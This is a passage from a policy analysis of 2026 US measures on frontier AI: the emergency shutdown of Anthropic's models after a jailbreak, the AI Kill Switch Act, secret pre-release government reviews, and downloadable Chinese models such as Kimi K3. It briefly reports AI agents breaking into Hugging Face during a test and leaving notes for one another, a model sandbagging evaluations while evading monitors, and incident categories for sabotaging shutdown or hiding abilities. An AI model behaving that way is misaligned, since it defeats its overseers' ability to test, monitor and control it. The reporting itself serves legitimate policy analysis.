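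A and B differ only in capability gain, and the two sides disagreed about the same thing in June. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding added almost nothing to what other models could do, while Sacks's description implies a large gain. With the scale, they could have seen where they disagreed, but they would still have needed a rater they both trusted. Anthropic has a commercial interest in low scores. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be a better choice if it rated every developer's jailbreaks and published the results. It tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

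A jailbreak's rating can also fall without any change to the model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been serious then but would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A stronger downloadable model can also lower the rating of a jailbreak in a hosted model, since attackers no longer need the jailbreak. The draft does not specify how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should order a company to withdraw a model.

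### What the shutdown cost

The order cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from the company's best models. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks out most of the laboratories' engineers. Their conclusion is probably an overestimate, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, to whom the ban did not apply. But Rozenshtein warned that the order could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

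Cybersecurity defenders also lost access to the models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe and Google, wrote to Lutnick that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Anyone using Mythos 5 to find flaws in a bank's software had to stop or switch to a weaker model, while attackers kept the tools they already had.

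The damage to allies' trust may last longer. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, and some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". A foreign hospital that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost the model overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. The reservation in the June letters gives such a hospital reason to keep a second supplier.

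Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such customers will turn to Chinese models, which they can download and keep. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as available across borders. Z.ai must have built the model before the order, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on the platform OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices could explain much of it. The order gave foreign customers another reason to switch, but these figures do not measure how many switched because of it.

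### The case for an emergency power

Despite these drawbacks, a government should be able to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. A company has strong reasons to play down a flaw in its main product, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Ordinary rulemaking takes too long when an attack may be days away. The shutdown came within a few hours of Lutnick's letter, which shows that withdrawal works on a hosted model.

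Anthropic accepts in principle that the government should be able to block a model. Days before the order, Amodei had written that it should have this power if outside assessment found the model's risks unacceptable, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose export controls on models, also concede that if the safeguards on a model like Mythos failed, the model could help an enemy attack banks or infrastructure.

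Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals do not care about export rules and that the government should focus on strengthening computer systems. That is a good argument against withdrawing a model whose abilities are already widely available, but it is much less convincing when no other model has the same abilities.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would add

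On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create an emergency power, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would require these companies to be able to shut their systems down and set rules for ordering them to do so.

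| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Reason for acting | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
| What the government can order | A licence requirement for all foreign nationals | Action in proportion to the incident, from suspending accounts to a full shutdown |
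| Reconsideration | No deadline | Company may ask within 48 hours; secretary has five days to answer |
| Court review | Ordinary lawsuit, as Legion tried | Federal appeals court in Washington, if the company files within 60 days |
| Penalty for disobeying | Criminal and civil penalties | Up to $20 million a day |

The secretary would also have to report each order to Congress, and the company would have to warn users as far as practical. Both requirements are clear improvements on a private letter.

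The definition of a covered incident is less satisfactory. It includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It excludes anything during structured testing. Amazon's jailbreak would not have qualified, because testers found it and nobody reported harm. If criminals used a jailbreak to attack banks, the government might have to wait for $100 million in losses before it could act.

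The bill sets no minimum harm for loss of control. A system that pursues a goal its developer did not intend could qualify even if the result is trivial, and the proportionality requirement would be the only limit on the secretary. It is also unclear whether the bill covers the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a test, and the government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment.

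The deadlines give the company limited protection. An order would stay in force during an appeal, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the company would have to treat the silence as a refusal. The company would have 60 days to go to court, but the judges would have no deadline to rule. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, whereas orders under the FRONTIER Act would be temporary.

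Congress could combine the better parts of these proposals. The government should be able to issue an emergency order before anyone is hurt, but only if it shows the company, in confidence if necessary, evidence that the model gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. The same standard should apply to rival models. The order should expire within weeks unless a court extends it, and should restrict no more than the danger requires.

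In June, officials could have told Anthropic to block every cybersecurity request to Fable 5 while the company trained the new classifier. A determined attacker might have got around that block too, and security staff would still have lost a useful tool. But people who used Fable 5 to write reports or study for exams could have kept using it.

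## The US government's review of new models before release

The June export-control order took Fable 5 away from people already using it. If officials test a model before its release, they can find dangers before anyone depends on it. The Commerce Department had agreements with some developers to run such tests long before June. The White House has since added a more secretive review, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what counts as a model of concern.

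### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, under its old name, the AI Safety Institute, it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

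NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak. They might miss this if they tested only the public version. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

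The review depends on the developers' cooperation. NIST describes the purpose as sharing information and encouraging voluntary improvements, and mentions no power to delay a release. The public learns little about the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about them. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models.

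### What the June executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic's models. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) 60 days to create two things.

Officials had to create a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking, and set the score or ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. Developers and researchers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

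The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order's definition. Even if an education ministry could see the results, it would learn nothing from them about the model's effects on pupils.

The other is a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

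The order counts those 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, officials could have access from 30 January, two months before the public. The order does not require the company to wait if officials are still testing on 1 March, and it does not specify what officials may do if the results worry them.

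Section 3 of the order ends with a statement that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under Section 3. Export-control law still applies, as Anthropic found ten days later. A developer also could not sue on the basis of the statement alone, because a general clause at the end of the order rules out any right that a company could enforce in court.

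Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft in May. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a leaked text of the draft with the final order and finds only one major difference, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. The review was apparently "voluntary" in both versions. OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks, so a 90-day wait could erase a company's entire lead. But the cut also gives testers less time, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks.

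### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI said in early June that it would comply with the order, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Its next model, GPT-5.6, was ready before the framework. On 26 June the company released it to about 20 unnamed customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request.

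It is less clear how far the government chose those customers. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman's reported remark suggests that officials decided who got access, which would be a much larger concession than giving them a list of names, but the remark reached the public second-hand.

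OpenAI complied but objected, saying that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" and presenting the preview as a temporary step. The company said GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross its own risk threshold. It acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. Officials had not published a standard that would explain why such a model needed a smaller launch.

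On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. That was 12 days after the preview began on 26 June, well within the 30 days in the order. But OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities before the preview, so the review may have taken longer. De Mooy (2026) observes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when it ends.

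### Gold Eagle and the lists of approved users

The executive order also told the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and willing companies to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real, and decide which patches should come first. This could spare volunteer maintainers some of the kind of duplicate reports that Project Glasswing produced. However, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

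The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. That week CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration would now decide which organisations could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme themselves. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, one source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access.

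A White House official denied the report, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. This does not fully address the report, because approving a model's release is different from approving a list of its early users. The government could let OpenAI choose the launch date and still insist on removing a Korean telecoms company from the list.

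The order provides for developers and officials to choose trusted partners together, which matches part of what CNBC described. It does not give the clearinghouse any part in that choice or let officials make it alone. If CNBC's sources are right, the administration has gone further than its own order, but the available reports do not establish whether it has.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

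On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete and that agencies had met the deadline. The benchmark and the threshold used in the process are classified. The order does not classify the framework itself, but the official said this did not mean the government was "going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Three unnamed sources then told Axios that the White House had no plan to publish the framework (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

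Staff from more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went through the framework in meetings at the White House on 4 August. Outsiders know about its contents from people who were involved in the meetings or heard about them afterwards. The table compares what these people told Axios and other outlets with the published order.

| | Published executive order | Unnamed sources on the framework |
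|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| When officials get the model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners do | As close to public release as possible, instead of at an early stage |
| Who reviews it | The NSA director determines what is covered | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
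| How officials protect it | Unspecified rules on secrecy, security and insiders | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' use |
| Who else gets it early | Partners that the developer and government choose together | No clear criteria; no word on foreign governments |

"Closed" here means the developer keeps the weights private. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) separately reports the exemption for open models, so it is one of the better-supported details.

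The two definitions of a covered model do not match. The order refers to hacking ability, while the phrase "national security risks" could include biological weapons or anything else an official considers dangerous. A developer whose model is excellent at chemistry but mediocre at hacking could not tell from these definitions whether the government would want to review it.

The limit on employees' use may be the most important detail and is among the least clear. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes it to mean that the developer's own staff could use the model less, or not at all, during the review. That would address a real gap, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model. But if companies submit only models nearly ready for launch, their staff may already have used them for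 months. Those agents had begun leaving notes for one another in May, long before any review of a finished model would have started.

The claim that the framework was complete is open to some doubt, because people at the 4 August meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Semafor, in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, expected the framework to mirror the reviews that officials were already carrying out. Companies that were not invited had to decide whether to join a process whose terms they had not seen.

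The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The review of GPT-6 Astra

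The government has reviewed at least one major model since August. Altman confirmed in early September that officials had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and he called the review a "productive process". He told Axios that participation was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that officials had not identified anything the company needed to change.

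OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to organisations in the Daybreak programme on 3 September. It planned to give paying ChatGPT users and API customers access within days, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). US officials had asked for a restricted launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI rated below its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. They apparently made no requests about Astra, although it was the first model OpenAI rated as reaching that threshold.

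There are innocent explanations. OpenAI had strengthened Astra's safeguards and blocked its most advanced hacking abilities for both groups of users. Officials may also have finished their tests before the launch this time. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Astra passed a demanding test, the test was easy, or OpenAI had become better at dealing with the White House.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra does not mention the government's review, but it reports a finding that matters for any review based on test scores. In adversarial tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall than GPT-5.6. Still, a low score on the NSA's benchmark would be reassuring only if testers had good reason to think that the model had not deliberately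 done badly.

### Whether this is licensing in all but name

Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, let an authority block a release, or set a penalty for releasing without permission. It is unclear whether companies now behave as if it did.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The administration sets secret standards, influences who gets models early, and has a say in when everyone else gets them. On this account, the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the penalty that makes the system work. Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI abandoned a planned launch because officials asked it to.

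People with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, predicted a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than the Biden administration's policy, as Nolan reports. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described a system of "soft compliance". In her view, a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source familiar with the discussions who said that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces".

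The Astra review is evidence on the other side. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) argues that officials had no approval to give or withhold, and that OpenAI's own classification of the model was the binding one. That is legally correct, but the review led to no request, so it cannot show how OpenAI would have responded to one.

"Licensing in all but name" fairly describes the review of GPT-5.6. The company wanted to launch, but officials wanted it to wait, and it did so until they were satisfied. The description is plausible but unproven for later reviews. The clearest evidence against it would be a developer releasing a covered model against officials' wishes without the government taking any action.

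An informal system may also be harder to challenge than a formal one. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose preclearance without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But courts can act only if someone sues, and OpenAI had little to gain from suing over a request it had agreed to. Its customers would have struggled to identify a government decision to challenge.

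### Favouritism and the advantage of large firms

Secrecy makes abuse easier to hide. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, as a trusted partner before an election, or that holds back one company's model while a competitor linked to the president's family launches its own. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but the administration's long dispute with Anthropic makes it reasonable to want a safeguard stronger than officials' good intentions. Published criteria would not prevent favouritism, but they would at least let a rejected company point to the rule that officials had ignored.

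The advantage for large firms is less speculative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while companies without an invitation never saw the final version. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that developers of open models were largely left out of the preview. A company that knows what reviewers look for can prepare while its model is still in training, but a newcomer may not find out until it is ready to launch.

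Smaller developers also worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Nolan found that some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. A hospital's purchasing department might treat a completed review as a mark of quality, even though the review covers hacking and not the quality of the model's medical answers. But developers outside the framework avoid a month of delay and the work of preparing for inspection, which helps companies trying to catch up.

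The choice of early customers can distort competition among users too. About 20 organisations had GPT-5.6 for 12 days before their rivals. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models by August, and there are no published rules for joining them. A short head start probably makes little difference to a bank, but it could matter a great deal to a security firm racing a competitor to find the same flaws.

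### The government's case

The first argument for the review is speed. The administration designed it in 60 days, while Congress had not passed a federal law on frontier models by early December. Officials can also revise a voluntary process as soon as a new kind of model appears. De Mooy, a critic of the secrecy, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have long done this with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Conner concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Anthropic.

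The government also has good reason to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing the tests might reveal which systems it considers vulnerable or which methods of attack it has learned from intelligence. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do well on harmless versions and badly on the ones that matter. But secrecy can make it harder for companies to fix problems, since most of their staff lack security clearances and the engineers responsible for a fix may not be allowed to know what the problem is.

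The argument that developers keep the final decision is weaker. They do formally keep it, and Astra's launch is consistent with that, but a company has little real freedom to ignore a request if the same government can shut down its best models overnight.

None of these arguments explains why the framework itself has to be secret. The White House official who defended the decision did not claim that publishing it would endanger security. Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run such reviews so that people can see and question them. That would make secrecy by default harder to maintain, though civilian reviewers would still need the NSA's expertise in hacking.

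### What officials could publish without revealing the benchmark

For decades, the US government has published the key lengths at which its export controls on encryption apply, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. De Mooy suggests similar public criteria for AI, based on computing power or broad types of ability. Developers could then predict before training ends whether officials would want to review a model.

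OpenAI has shown that a company can describe a dangerous ability without helping anyone acquire it. According to OpenAI, a model at the Critical level can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them largely by itself. The NSA could publish a threshold in similar terms and keep the test questions secret, and attackers would learn almost nothing from the threshold.

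The rules for choosing trusted partners are even easier to publish. Anthropic has listed the evidence that applicants need for its programme, such as testing credentials and secure devices. The government could publish its own requirements and its priorities, for instance whether a water company comes before a bank. It could keep partners' names secret where publishing them would give attackers a target.

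Officials could also publish how the process works:

- the event that starts the 30-day clock, and who can extend it;
- the possible outcomes, from release without conditions to a restriction under a named law;
- a developer's right to written reasons, with secret details removed, and to an appeal outside the reviewing agencies;
- yearly totals of reviews, with their length and results.

De Mooy wants developers to be free to release a model when the 30-day review ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power. If officials have found a serious danger by then, they should be able to name a law that lets them act on it, and if no such law exists, it is up to Congress to write one. This is a response to the objection, which officials might raise, that a model does not become safe just because the deadline has passed. A fixed end date would also give agencies a reason to hire enough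 testers instead of making companies wait.

Yearly totals would be least useful at the start, when there may be only a few reviews and anyone could guess which company each one concerned. Little confidentiality would be lost, since OpenAI's executives have discussed the Astra review openly with reporters. Customers would gain more from a short public notice after each review, stating how long it took and whether officials had asked for changes. A bank could then plan for delays, and a foreign government could see whether American officials had restricted a model its hospitals were about to buy.

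## Models anyone can download

The access programmes, the June export-control order and the US review all depend on a model staying on servers that someone can switch off. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. It introduced Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights later that month. K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version, followed on 23 October, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

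K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. An ordinary laptop cannot run it, but a company that owns or rents enough servers can. Moonshot has no list of who runs it.

### What publishing the weights changes

A security firm can run K3 on its own machines without anyone's approval, and Moonshot can neither see what the firm does with the model nor take it back. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could sue a cloud provider that ignored this requirement, but the licence will not deter ransomware gangs from using the model.

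Safeguards also become unreliable, since people with the weights can often train them away. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) only had to ask again a few times before it complied. K3's safeguards were weak while Moonshot was still hosting it, and did not stop the model from attempting attacks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). So publishing the weights removed less protection than it would have from a model like Fable 5.

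Downloadable models give users privacy and independence. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone, and no company or government can change or withdraw the hospital's copy. A foreign hospital that lost access to Fable 5 in June would still have had any model it had downloaded. Prices are often lower too. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

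Researchers can study a downloaded model without asking its maker. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3 for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and AISI needs model weights for some of its safety research. Small open models can also work without an internet connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who use them to diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal.

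An education ministry could even gain visibility by hosting a model for its schools. It would then hold the usage records itself and could study, under its own privacy rules, how pupils use the model for essays.

### Moonshot's cut to K3.1 Pro's training

As Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the general coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

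Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. The original K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

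Few developers publish such a comparison, and this one is good evidence that removing the data reduced the skill, though only modestly. Without the cuts, the new training would have added 57 points to K3's score, and the cuts reduced that gain by fewer than ten points. Much of the ability to hack apparently comes with being good at programming. The test may understate the effect a little, because a model that solves nine tasks in ten can't show much more ability on it. The share of failed tasks doubled with the cuts, so they might matter more on harder tasks.

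The result does not show that the cuts will last. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model on security material, and Moonshot's comparison does not measure how much skill that would restore. The test also covered only exploits for known flaws, not finding new flaws or moving through a company's network. An attacker who wants a better tool can download another model, such as DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

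Moonshot said it did not want open models to advance what AI can do in hacking, a narrower aim than making K3.1 Pro safe. It said the model remained behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months.

### How much time a restriction buys

The best current estimate of the general lag is also about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score and counted the days between the two releases.

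K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. On 3 December it still led the open models, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. It had reached the level of Fable 5, the model the Commerce Department forced offline in June.

The lag seems longer for hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against a whole network, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but on average reached only step 17 of a 32-step attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 never gained full control of the program in 41 exploit tasks, which the best models did about 20 times.

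Newer open models have probably narrowed that gap. In September, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier (cited in House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

Restricting a hosted model gives defenders about as much time as the lag before a comparable model can be downloaded. If the September finding is right, Project Glasswing gave them roughly five months before attackers could download a model about as good at writing exploits. After that, refusing Mythos Preview to a small security firm did little to keep this ability from criminals. Restricting the next, stronger model gives defenders a new period of protection, so vetted access is still useful, but only for the latest models. A lag of three months would give defenders about as long as the 90 days that maintainers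 customarily get to fix a single reported flaw.

The House committee reports that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, keeping a model from the public also makes it harder to copy, which may lengthen the lag. It would not slow developers who make the same advance independently.

CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are, because the lag doesn't measure how dangerous their abilities are. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, but many small companies have none either.

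### The argument that the gap will shrink

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with little money will catch up with rich ones because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. They start from a standard formula for a model's loss, *L*, which measures how badly it predicts text:

*L*(*C*) = *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup> + *L*<sub>0</sub>

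Here *C* is computing power, *A* is a constant, and *L*<sub>0</sub> is a floor that no model can get below. With α at 0.155, ten times as much computing power removes only about 30% of the loss above the floor.

They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips, which multiply the computing power a dollar buys by 1.4 a year (*g*<sub>h</sub>), and from better methods, which multiply its effect by 2.8 (*g*<sub>a</sub>). With *g*<sub>i</sub> for the growth in spending, the gap in loss is widest at time

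*t* = ln[ln(*g*<sub>h</sub>*g*<sub>a</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub>) / ln(*g*<sub>h</sub>*g*<sub>a</sub>)] / (α ln *g*<sub>i</sub>)

which works out at about 3.3 years. After that both models approach the floor and the gap closes. An older estimate of α moves the peak to around ten years.

The argument assumes that both developers train on the same kind of data, that better methods reach everyone, and that loss is a fair guide to useful ability. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from their own practice, or for contests decided by a small advantage. Both exceptions matter here because K3.1 Pro owes much of its improvement to reinforcement learning, and hacking is a contest between attacker and defender. The paper also compares small budgets with large ones rather than open models with hosted ones, and Moonshot spends far more than $1,000.

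Even if the argument is right, a smaller gap in ability does not have to mean a shorter lag in time. In these equations, the small developer's effective computing power grows about fourfold a year and the large one's about fourteenfold. After ten years, the small developer would reach the level the large one had reached after about five. It would be almost five years behind, and that lag would still be growing even as the difference in loss shrank. The lag matters to a government trying to keep a particular ability from attackers.

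Measurements are a better guide for now, but they are mixed. The lag AISI measures in hacking has narrowed, but on Raschka's scale Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and K3 was 95. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also warn against judging every generation by one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the period it comes from. Officials should probably plan for a lag of a few months and measure it again with each major release.

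### How four sets of rules treat open models

The White House leaves open models out of its voluntary review. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* adds that the framework explicitly avoids restricting open models after their release. The exemption from review is odd because developers of open models give up the power to withdraw them, while developers that keep that power may face a month of review. In July, CAISI helped test K3 outside the framework, and it published the results four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights.

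The EU's narrower exemption lets providers of open-source models skip some of the AI Act's documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters at a time, so by the usual formula it would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if Moonshot had trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. Its licence may also be too restrictive to count as open-source. The Commission could then demand documents and order K3 off the market. Hosting companies in Europe would have to comply, but copies on private servers would keep working.

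China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. K3 and K3.1 Pro should be safe from the controls, but even a simplified licence would let Beijing hold back a successor. The draft does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website or an API, which is the kind of use that the American order of June stopped.

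The strictest proposal applies to users of these models. On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the US House, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Its 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen also want an American programme to build open models.

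The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison works for dependence, since companies build products around a cheap model and may need months to replace it. It works less well for spying, because a company can run a downloaded model without sending customers' data to its maker. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers and has not paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A model run this way could still have hidden flaws that ordinary tests miss.

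A ban limited to sensitive work is defensible for that reason. Contractors would lose some quality, since switching from K3.1 Pro to Ergo means giving up about three months of progress on Raschka's scale. The ban would not reduce misuse, because it would apply only to federal contractors and not to attackers.

### Tracking use through hosts and download sites

Open models are harder to monitor than hosted ones, but much of their use passes through companies that governments can regulate. The open model K3 is too large for most organisations to run themselves, so many will rent access from a hosting firm. One such firm, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice what OpenAI's API was handling at the end of March.

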